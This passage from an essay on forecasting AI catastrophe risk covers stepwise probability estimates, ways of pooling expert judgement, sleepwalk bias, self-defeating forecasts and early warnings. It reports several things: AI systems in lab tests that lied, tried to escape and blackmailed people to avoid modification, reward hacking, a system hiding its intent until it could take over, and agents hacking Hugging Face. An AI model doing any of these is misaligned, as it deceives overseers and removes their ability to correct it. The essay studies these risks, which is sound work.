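A better test is to compare direct estimates of the risk with the product of the estimates for each step. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), surveyed 42 people from online forums where AI risk is a common topic. They estimated the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence, and also estimated the overall risk directly. The average direct estimate was 23.2%, while the product of the average answers for the steps was 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves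 at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

The gap was larger among superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2023. Their median answers for his six steps multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. Part of that gap may come from using medians, because the product of several medians isn't generally the median of the products. Still, the gap is in the direction the critics predicted in all three comparisons.

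The same reluctance can make a catastrophe look too likely. Someone might list six things that must all go right for humanity to keep control, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that humanity has only a 26% chance of doing so. Whether the forecaster overestimates or underestimates the risk depends on which outcome they break into a series of required steps.

### Where Carlsmith and Soares disagree

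Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks Carlsmith's estimate is far too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he gives figures for the three-step version.

| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
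| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| The unsafe ones in use take power from humanity, with catastrophic results | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

The two men's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 17. They disagree only slightly about whether the technology will arrive, and most about what happens after people start using unsafe systems.

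Soares expects the most dangerous abilities to arrive suddenly. A system that could work out 90% of a design for lethal nanomachines couldn't do 90% of the damage, but one that could finish the design might be able to kill everyone. People would then have little chance to learn from smaller accidents. Carlsmith doubts that technology usually works like this. The first powered aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and engineers spent years improving them before one could cross the Atlantic. Neither example can establish how AI will develop. But if Carlsmith and Soares had stated only their total risk estimates, they wouldn't have known to argue about whether dangerous abilities will arrive suddenly.

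Soares also gives some probability to catastrophes that don't fit all the steps. Carlsmith agrees that his total is a lower bound even for the kind of disaster he describes. Someone might release an unsafe system by accident, for example, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The 5% figure is also not an estimate of the total risk from AI, because it leaves out deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon.

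Carlsmith also has doubts in the other direction. His argument describes a very specific course of events, and he suspects that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He adds that the people he discusses the subject with are heavily selected for being worried about it. He then worked on existential risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and has since joined the AI company Anthropic, a move he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Other critics question whether AI systems would seek power at all. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to mathematical results meant to show that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power.

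### The average and the typical case

Bates used the survey to show what happens when forecasters are very unsure about each step. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers together, and repeated the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. The typical result, measured by the geometric mean, was 1.6%. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

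Most of the totals are low because one low answer makes the whole product low, however high the others are. Four answers of 60%, one of 10% and one of 100% multiply to 1.3%.

Bates infers that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. But the overall probability is the average across the possible worlds, which can be much higher than the typical value. Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four possible totals are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10% and the typical value is 9%, but the average is 25%. An insurer would again set the price from the average.

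In Bates's simulation, the average was about 9.6%, six times the typical value. It was lower than the 18.7% mainly because Bates averaged the survey answers in a way that gives extra weight to those near 0% or 100%. Bates accepts that people could argue about which figure represents fair betting odds. The average is the right figure for a decision that depends on expected losses.

Drawing each answer separately also ignores the links between one person's answers. If an optimist answers 10% to all six questions and a pessimist answers 90%, multiplying each person's answers and averaging the two results gives 27%. Mixing their answers at random before multiplying gives an average of only 1.6%, as in the exam example. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the average rose to about 17% and the typical value to about 2.3%.

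The survey is more useful for showing which question matters most. The self-described experts gave a 76% chance that a misbehaving AI with powerful resources would disempower humanity, compared with 57% for all respondents. This step accounts for more than half of the gap between the two products, 18.7% and 29.6%, and Carlsmith and Soares disagree most about a similar step. Bates recommends that funders spend more on finding out whether people could contain such a system. That is sensible, although the spread of opinion among 42 forum readers can't show how likely each answer is to be true.

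### Reporting ignorance separately

Lohn objects that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star, two are blank, and you don't know what is on the other three. You could then answer three questions about the next roll:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? You know of one face with a star, so your *belief* is 1/6.
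- How much room does the evidence leave for a star? You can rule out only two faces, so the *plausibility* is 4/6.
- How likely is a star? One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so a reasonable *probability* is 1/3.

In ordinary probability, someone who is 17% sure of a star must be 83% sure that no star will come up. Lohn divides the 83% into 33% for the two blank faces and 50% for the three unseen ones. He makes the same point with a courtroom example, where a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. The accusation supports an 80% belief in Mustard's guilt, but the other 20% isn't evidence of his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right man.

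Lohn writes an expert's view as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one, and the other quantities follow from them:

- Belief = C
- Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N
- Probability = C / (C + N)

Two experts who both say "25%" may therefore hold very different views.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
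|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| An expert with no ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| An expert with almost no evidence: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The expert with no ignorance treats the catastrophe as a spin of a wheel with known odds, so more research wouldn't change the estimate. The expert with almost no evidence might change the estimate completely after a small discovery. Lohn adds that someone who says 25% may mean a belief of 25% with no evidence against, written [0.25, 0, 0.75], rather than a probability. Even groups that publish probabilities of 0.1% and 25% could share the same belief and differ only in how much evidence they see against a catastrophe.

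Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The remainder that neither body of evidence accounts for is ignorance.

The weakest part of the method is how it converts the triplet into a probability. For an expert with the triplet [0.001, 0, 0.999], Lohn's formula gives a probability of 100%, because the expert has a little evidence for a catastrophe and none against. Another convention divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. In the earlier examples, it gives 42% instead of 33% for the die, and 49.9% instead of 25% for the expert with almost no evidence. Converting a triplet that is mostly ignorance into a probability requires an assumption about the unknown part.

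Belief and plausibility are also harder to test than probabilities. A forecaster who reports a belief of zero and a plausibility of 100% for every event will never be wrong, but the forecasts will contain no information. Lohn acknowledges that experts may be less accurate with these measures because they have had less practice, although he thinks they could be more accurate if people find it easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether the expert's claim is true. His main aim is to help people describe and communicate risk, rather than to measure it better.

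### Combining two experts

Lohn's method for combining experts starts by multiplying every part of one triplet by every part of the other. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe, another is 20% confident, and both are certain about the rest. Their triplets are then [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0].

- Both expect a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- Both expect no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
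- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and scales up the rest to add up to one, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. If an expert's triplet includes some ignorance, that part contradicts nothing, so its product with the other expert's certainty still counts as certainty.

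Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles but reached different conclusions, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which produces a compromise between their triplets.

| How the analyst interprets "15%" and "20%" | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
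| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| As above, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

The same two statements can produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32% and a plausibility from 4% to 100%. Asking the experts for their full triplets would remove some of this variation, but the analyst would still have to choose a rule and decide how far to trust each expert.

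Wrongly assuming independence can cause as large an error when combining experts' beliefs as it does in a chain of steps. If ten experts each assign a belief of 15% to a catastrophe and have no evidence against it, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 80% (1 − 0.85¹⁰). That would be reasonable if each expert had found separate evidence, but if all ten had based their beliefs on the same paper, the combined belief should still be 15%.

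Lohn concedes that the rules can give strange results and that none is always the right choice. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a well-known example. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. A tumour is the only diagnosis both allow, so Dempster's rule assigns it 100%, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule instead assigns almost all the weight to ignorance, which seems a better description of two doctors who flatly disagree. Experts on AI risk disagree about as sharply, so the choice of rule could matter a great deal.

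### Choosing when the gap is wide

The rule in the earlier example costs $10 billion and halves the chance of a $10 trillion disaster, so it is worth adopting if that chance is above 0.2%. For Lohn's expert with almost no evidence, the belief of 0.1% is below this threshold and the plausibility of 99.7% is far above it. An official who acts only on positive evidence would reject the rule, while one who guards against any risk the evidence doesn't rule out would adopt it. An official could compromise by taking a weighted average of belief and plausibility, but would then have to justify the weights. Here, a weight of just over 0.1% on plausibility would be enough to favour the rule.

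Lohn expects that high plausibility figures may lead governments to act more aggressively. A sceptic could reply that this rewards ignorance, because a danger counts as more plausible the less anybody knows about it. The same reasoning can also be used against restrictions on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, and if there is little evidence against that claim, it is also highly plausible. An official who tried to avoid every plausible disaster could then neither adopt the restrictions nor reject them.

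The official must still do one or the other. Carlsmith observes that people's actions often amount to bets about the future, even if they never state a forecast. Reporting a wide gap doesn't remove the need to weigh the possibilities, but it can show whether finding out more before deciding is worthwhile.

Suppose a bet on the die costs $1 and pays $3 if a star comes up. Since the probability of a star is 1/3 for both the half-seen die and a die you know has two stars, you would break even on average with either. If someone offers to show you all the faces before you bet, the offer is worthless for the die you already know. For the half-seen die, it is worth about 15 cents if each hidden face has a one-in-three chance of having a star, because you can refuse the bet if you find fewer than two stars and accept it if you find more than two.

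That calculation uses only ordinary probability, applied to the number of stars as well as to the roll. Lohn accepts that giving a range of possible values with a probability for each is better than one number, but he objects that analysts can rarely justify the assumptions this requires. The one-in-three chance for each hidden face is such an assumption. Without that assumption, we would know that looking might be useful but not how much to pay to look.

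The gap also matters for writing laws on AI risk. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators set a tolerable level of risk in advance and compare developers' estimates with it. If the limit were 1%, a system judged by Lohn's expert who has almost no evidence would pass if the law used belief (0.1%), but fail if it used probability (25%) or plausibility (99.7%). A law that required low plausibility would require developers to produce evidence that their system is safe, whereas a law that let regulators intervene only when belief was high would require regulators to produce evidence that the system is dangerous.

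## The view that dangers seen early tend to be averted

Some people think that forecasts of disaster tend to be too high because forecasters underestimate how hard others will work to prevent one. On this view, a danger that people notice early is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one they notice late or never. For people to avert it, five things must go right:

1. Somebody notices the pathway.
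2. The people who could act believe that it is real.
3. They decide that preventing it is worth the cost.
4. They find a fix in time.
5. They put the fix in place, and it works.

If each of the five steps is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of completing all five is 59%. But people can sometimes try again after a failure. Officials who ignore a report may believe it after a small accident. If there is time for three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 93% (1 − 0.41³). Noticing a danger early therefore helps partly by allowing more attempts. The 93% is too high if the same obstacle, such as cost, would block every attempt.

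### Sleepwalk bias

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), the philosopher Stefan Schubert argued that people often underestimate how much others will do to avoid a disaster. He called this sleepwalk bias because it amounts to assuming that people will sleepwalk into trouble. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, and fears about the year 2000 computer problem.

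Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The other is that people confuse forecasts with warnings.

He adds that speakers may have a reason to blur the two. A forecast that disaster is likely despite everything people will do is more alarming than a warning about what will happen if nobody acts, because everyone knows that somebody will act. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives climate scientists as an example. They are often more conservative in scientific papers than in the popular media. If they publicly allowed for future regulation and green technology, they might weaken the concern that leads people to regulate and invest.

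Schubert claims only that sleepwalk bias is one reason to be somewhat less worried about existential risk, and other reasons could outweigh it. People who study such risks may already have corrected for the bias, or overcorrected. He also thinks it would be dangerous to do less about existential risk because of this argument, since optimistic forecasts can be self-defeating too.

After readers replied with disasters that people had failed to prevent, such as the First World War, Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

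- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is unclear whether the catastrophe will happen, or the people who could act can't easily observe it. Schubert gives the financial crisis as an example, and possibly artificial general intelligence.
- People can see the danger, but voters care more about immediate problems, as with climate change.
- The people who need to cooperate are in conflict, or each would rather leave the cost to others.
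- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Schubert guesses that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and those that don't, which would lead them to overestimate sleepwalking in most cases and underestimate it in some. He recommends estimating the likely response to each risk separately. Advanced AI could meet all five conditions, so sleepwalk bias could be common without making forecasts about AI too high.

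One reader compared Schubert's idea with the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert replied that his claim concerns the average error in people's predictions, so a few unprevented disasters don't refute it. A few examples of prevented disasters don't establish it either. Another reader pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of past predictions, which is hard to collect. The test would also have to separate forecasts from warnings, because preventing a disaster doesn't show that a warning about it was wrong.

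### Gradual progress and smaller failures

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah applied a similar argument to AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would have less serious failures before they could cause extinction. He also expected developers to respond to those failures by correcting the underlying problem rather than just patching the symptoms.

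Shah's example was fairness: somebody noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly, and a great deal of research followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is good evidence that researchers notice problems and take them seriously, but weaker evidence that they solve them, since Shah describes the research and not its results. It also involves a harm that companies could tolerate while they looked for a solution.

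Shah made a very rough guess of 90% that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people in pursuit of its own goals. The guess left out other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse. It also assumed that the field of AI safety had vanished, leaving behind its existing research and a community of conscientious AI researchers who would fix faults as they found them. The implied 10% is therefore not an estimate of the total risk from AI, or of the risk if nobody acts. Shah said that 90% felt far too confident but was still the number that seemed right.

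He gave several other reasons for optimism. More capable systems would probably use concepts similar to ours, which would make them easier to understand. Their goals might also be easier to change than the classic arguments assume. And developers would be careful because extinction would kill them too. The last reason is only partly reassuring, because a developer who accepts a small chance of dying for a large reward also accepts that chance for everyone else.

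Most of Shah's optimism depended on progress being gradual. If AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at about 70%, perhaps more. Even if gradual progress carried no risk, a total risk of 10% would allow at most a 14% chance of such a jump (0.10 ÷ 0.70), assuming both figures allow for the same response. Soares, who put the total risk far higher than Carlsmith did, expects the most dangerous abilities to arrive suddenly. Much of the disagreement about whether people will avert a catastrophe may therefore be about how AI will develop.

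Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also doubted that AI would advance in one sudden jump. He told Lempel, Wiblin and Harris in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020) that AI takes over human tasks a few at a time. By the time one system can do everything a person can, other systems may already outperform people at most tasks. A fundamental safety problem would probably have caused smaller failures by then, and institutions would have had time to prepare.

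Garfinkel accepted that people can see a gradual danger coming and still do too little, as with climate change. But he thought they were much better off than if they had woken up one day to find the climate completely different.

Garfinkel also criticised arguments that count the possible designs for an AI system and conclude that, since most are dangerous, the one people build probably will be too. By the same reasoning, an aeroplane would probably have an open window, since most possible arrangements of its windows leave at least one open. With 100 windows, only one arrangement in about 10³⁰ has them all closed, but engineers choose it every time, and the count ignores their choice. However, engineers can only choose a safe design if they can recognise one, and an AI system's goals are much harder to inspect than an aeroplane's windows.

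### Getting a fix into a large model

Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Google DeepMind. In an interview Wiblin recorded for 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Shah said he still thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. He was giving his own opinion, not his employer's.

One of Shah's reasons concerns how developers train AI. They might accidentally reward a system for deceiving them, but he expects training tasks to last a week or a month at most. The natural prediction is that the system will take shortcuts to score well over that period, which is known as reward hacking. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. Shah said that short-term deception might still develop into long-term deception, since no argument rules it out.

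Shah still expected people to see many problems in advance and act on them. However, he acknowledged that AI systems may at some point become powerful enough to take over, and that methods developers tested before that point must still work after it. A system that knew where that point was could behave well until it had passed it, so Shah considered the good behaviour of current systems weak evidence about future ones. People can still oversee current systems and follow their reasoning, so developers haven't yet faced the problems that originally worried him.

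According to the interview, Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk and ask what had changed their minds. With perhaps one exception, they named an improvement in what AI could do, such as the release of GPT-4. If experts are convinced mainly by seeing a new ability, an early description of the danger may persuade few of them until systems with that ability exist, which would leave less time to find a fix.

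Even when a company knows what to do, making the change can be difficult. Gemini, Google's main AI model, is a single set of numerical weights that has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, running quickly and speaking many languages. Changing the training process to improve safety can unexpectedly make something else worse. Shah said his team knew of many safety improvements but could make only a few at a time. He suggested that outsiders treat AI companies as if they were apathetic, even though the companies do care, and explain exactly what to change and why it won't cause problems elsewhere.

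Filters that block particular requests or outputs are easier to change than the model itself, but they can't solve every problem. The number of known dangers also matters. A team that knows of ten problems but can make only three changes to each new model will leave at least seven unsolved, however early it found them.

Shah believes that AI abilities improve smoothly enough for developers to estimate roughly what the next model will be able to do. A model's inclination to behave badly is less predictable, because small changes late in training can have large effects. Progress that is smooth relative to the computing power and labour put into it can also be very fast in calendar time. If AI speeds up research, Shah expects it to speed up safety research about as much. He is less confident that it would help governments work faster, so regulation may be the slowest part of the response.

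The incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face supports Shah's view that failures short of extinction will come first, but it doesn't show whether developers will correct the cause in time.

### How a response changes the forecast

Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening if nobody responds to the danger and a 1% chance if people do, and that a response is 80% likely. The warning is 10%, and the forecast is

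0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%.

Someone who presents the 10% as a forecast overestimates the risk by a factor of 3.6. Giving the response only a 50% chance results in an estimate of 5.5%, about twice the correct figure.

Sleepwalk bias can't easily explain why some estimates of AI risk are a hundred times higher than others. If the chance of a response is q, the chance of catastrophe is at least (1 − q) times what it would be without a response, even if the response works perfectly. Accounting for a response can therefore lower an estimate a hundredfold only if the response is at least 99% likely and removes almost all of the risk. For sleepwalk bias alone to explain a hundredfold gap between two groups that agree about the risk without a response, one group would have to ignore the response while the other was nearly certain that it would come and succeed.

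The same formula gives an estimate of how much naming a danger could help. If a response would have been only 30% likely without publicity, the forecast would have been 7.3%, so publicity has reduced it by 4.5 percentage points, to 2.8%. But if people relax when they read the new figure and the chance of a response falls to 40%, the risk rises to 6.4%.

### When the announcement changes the risk

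The forecaster now has a harder problem, because the risk depends on the number that the forecaster announces. Suppose an announced probability p leads to a true risk of

0.4 × (1 − 1.5p).

| Announced probability | Resulting risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 4% |

If nobody sees any danger, the risk is 40%. A forecaster who announces 40% alarms people enough to reduce it to 16%. But announcing 16% would reassure them, and the risk would rise to 30%. Only one number remains correct after the announcement, and we can find it by setting the announced probability equal to the resulting risk:

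p = 0.4 × (1 − 1.5p) = 0.4 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.4 and p = 0.25.

A forecaster who didn't know the formula could still approach 25% by repeatedly replacing the last forecast with the risk that resulted from announcing it, giving 40%, 16%, 30%, 22%, 27% and so on. This works only if people don't react too strongly. If they reacted twice as strongly, so that the risk was 0.4 × (1 − 3p) and fell to zero for any announcement above 33%, the consistent forecast would be about 18%, but a forecaster who started at 40% would alternate between 40% and zero forever.

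The consistent forecast may not do the most good. Announcing 60% would reduce the risk to 4%, so someone who cared only about preventing the catastrophe would have a reason to exaggerate. That might work once, but if people noticed that the forecaster's numbers were always far too high, they would probably respond less, and the formula would no longer hold.

Scoring forecasters on accuracy doesn't remove the temptation to exaggerate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that when a forecast affects the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally isn't the forecaster's honest belief. In the example here, announcing 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.188, where lower is better. Announcing 32% improves the score to 0.177, even though the risk would then be only 21%. The score improves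 because the more alarming forecast makes the catastrophe less likely, and unlikely events are easier to predict.

### When no consistent forecast exists

Economists and sociologists have studied predictions that change outcomes for almost a century. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because an influential forecast would change the economy it described. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton named the opposite of a self-defeating prediction, one that comes true because people believe it. His example, recounted in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), was a bank run. A false rumour that a healthy bank is about to fail leads customers to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

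Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern, one by Grunberg and Modigliani on market prices (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and one by Herbert Simon on election forecasts. They showed that a public prediction can come true even though it influences the outcome, as long as the outcome changes continuously (without sudden jumps) with the prediction.

For a probability, the proof can be drawn as a square with the announced probability along the bottom, the resulting risk up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is consistent. In the example above, the line touches the diagonal at 25%.

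If the true risk changes abruptly at some level of announced risk, there may be no accurate announcement to make. Suppose a government acts only when the announced risk is at least 20%, and the true risk is 5% if it acts and 40% if it doesn't. Announcing a risk below 20% leads to a true risk of 40%, and announcing 20% or more leads to a true risk of 5%, so no announcement can be accurate. A law that required safeguards only when an estimated risk passed a fixed limit could create this situation.

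*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example about Covid-19. If policymakers introduce social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always works, then no forecast can be correct. Some researchers call this the prophet's dilemma.

The dilemma is less common than it may seem, because it requires the forecaster to know exactly where the jump is. Suppose the forecaster thinks the government's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 30%. Raising the announced risk slightly then makes action slightly more likely, so the forecaster's expected risk falls smoothly from 40% to 5% as the announcement rises from 10% to 30%. If the forecaster announces about 21%, the expected risk is also about 21%. A reader of *Predictions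 about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* made the general point that such a match exists for any continuous response, even when the number announced is a probability.

A consistent forecast may still be impossible to find in practice. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation that describes the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a more general model, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Nobody has equations for how governments and companies would react to a given probability of an AI catastrophe.

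Computer scientists returned to the problem because predictions made by software also change what they predict. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that founded this area of research, Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it predicts is likely to default. The higher rate makes default more likely.

Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who can partly randomize forecasts can always match the outcomes on average, even if the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold. In the example with the 20% threshold, a forecaster facing many similar dangers could announce 20% for a random 57% of them and 19.9% for the rest. The government would act only on the dangers given 20%, and catastrophes would follow in about 20% of all cases (0.57 × 5% + 0.43 × 40%),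 matching the forecasts on average.

These forecasts would be accurate on average but nearly useless. The government would be deciding at random, and the average risk would be four times what it would be if the forecaster always announced 20%. Perdomo likewise shows that predictions can pass very demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the differences between cases. The method also helps little with a catastrophe that could happen only once.

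### Three claims about naming a danger

People who say that early warnings prevent disasters may be making any of three claims. The first is that naming a danger makes it less likely. The second is that dangers that are easy to name tend to be ones people are already dealing with. The third is about what someone should believe when they first learn of a danger.

Suppose 2% of people have a certain tumour, which kills half of them if nobody finds it and 10% if doctors treat it early. Without screening, a person's chance of dying from it is 1%. If a test finds every tumour early, the chance falls to 0.2%. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that doctors often predict an illness to prevent it.

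However, a patient who has just tested positive now has a 10% chance of dying, up from 0.2%. The result is bad news, even though the patient is much better off than someone with an undetected tumour. Similarly, learning of a new pathway to an AI catastrophe should usually raise our estimate of the risk at first, even if we expect people to respond.

How much a forecaster should raise a risk estimate after learning of a new danger depends on what the estimate already included. Suppose the forecaster assigns 3% to known pathways to catastrophe and 1% to pathways nobody has thought of, for a total of 4%. Someone then describes a new pathway with a 2% risk if nobody acts and a 0.5% risk after the likely response. If the forecaster had expected discoveries like this one, part of the 0.5% should come out of the 1% set aside for unknown pathways, and the total might barely change. If the discovery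 suggests that many more pathways remain, the forecaster might keep the 1% or increase it, which would bring the total to at least 4.5%.

Patients whose tumours are found by screening tend to live longer partly for a reason unrelated to treatment, which is that slow-growing tumours are detectable for longer before they cause symptoms, so a routine test is more likely to find them. Similarly, the dangers that people can describe clearly may be those that specialists already understand and have begun to deal with. Most of the named dangers could then fail to happen even if naming them had no effect. To show that naming a danger helped, we would need evidence that people acted because it had been named, or a comparison with a similar danger that nobody had named.

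Writing about a danger can also make it worse. Shah told Wiblin that developers once favoured training AI on more writing about AI safety, so that it could help with the research. Many now prefer to remove such writing from the training data, partly because an AI system might learn from it to imitate a malicious AI, and a misaligned system could use it to evade safeguards. Shah also said that sharing the details of tests for help with chemical or biological weapons could be dangerous. People can still benefit from knowing that such dangers exist, even if the details are kept private.

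### The case for conditional forecasts

A forecaster can avoid many of these problems by publishing separate probabilities for different responses. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this when it predicts temperatures for several possible levels of future emissions. For the catastrophe in the earlier example, the forecaster would publish three numbers:

- The risk without a response is 10%.
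- The risk with a response is 1%.
- The chance of a response is 80%.

Anyone can calculate the 2.8% forecast from these figures. If the announcement persuades more people to act, the 80% will be out of date, but the 10% and the 1% can remain correct. Conditional forecasts also solve the prophet's dilemma. In Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example, no single forecast can be right, but "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right whatever policymakers do.

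*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* gives two further reasons to prefer conditional forecasts. Conditional forecasts would show when people disagree about an AI risk only because they expect different responses from companies and governments. They would also be more useful for making decisions. A single forecast of 2.8%, like Carlsmith's 5%, doesn't show how much the response reduces the risk, so an official can't tell from it whether the response is worth paying for.

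The condition has to include every important way in which the forecast affects the outcome. If a forecast leads the government to pass a law and also makes companies more careful, publishing it will still change a probability conditioned only on the law, because that condition leaves out what the companies do.

The risk in worlds where people respond to a danger is also different from the effect of their response. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out very dangerous or only slightly dangerous, and a law would halve the risk either way.

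| | Chance that the government passes the law | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| AI is slightly dangerous | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Average over the worlds with or without the law | | 8.2% | 5.6% |

The law appears to increase the risk, because governments are more likely to pass it when AI is very dangerous. A forecaster should therefore compare the risk with and without the law in our actual situation, whichever that is. The risk would be 5.5% with the law and 11% without it.

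Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If people respond to the danger, nobody will find out whether the 10% forecast for no response was accurate. A forecaster could announce 50% instead, frighten people into responding, and then earn a good score for the 1% forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts in such cases, even when the forecasts are conditional. One solution they offer is to tie part of the forecaster's reward to how well things turn out for the decision-maker. This would discourage forecasters from causing a needlessly expensive response, but the 10% would remain untested.

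## The view that early warning gives little protection

If each of the five steps from noticing a danger to fixing it has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 59%. If each has a 60% chance, the overall chance is only 8%, and three independent attempts would raise it to 22%. Some writers on AI risk think the lower figures are closer to the truth, and give reasons to expect trouble at every step.

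### Whether anyone would see a clear warning

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue that an AI system able to defeat humanity would not first make a clumsy, visible mistake that left people time to shut it down. In their view, any AI disaster that people survived would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, so people might draw the wrong lesson from it.

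Suppose a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon that killed a large part of the population. AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the AI into helping, the companies could say that a more intelligent AI would have noticed. Either way, the disaster would speed up the work that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop.

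Milder warning signs had already appeared by August 2025. In laboratory tests, AI systems had lied, tried to escape from the computers they ran on, and tried to blackmail people to avoid being modified. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in about 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if this happened. They describe the actual response as "a collective shrug". They accept that the behaviour was rare, occurred in contrived tests and may have been role-play. But they expect each later attempt to be only slightly more competent than the last, so that none seems like news.

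Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a large shock would be enough. Before Covid-19, some experts worried about laboratory leaks and about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Scientists still disagree about whether a leak caused the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have ended the riskiest experiments, yet these continued in most of the world. But we can't infer from one badly handled shock how often people handle them badly. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention a shock that led to a drastic response. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They conclude that a frightening event helps only if people have prepared for it, and they want governments to halt the development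 of the most advanced AI without waiting for one.

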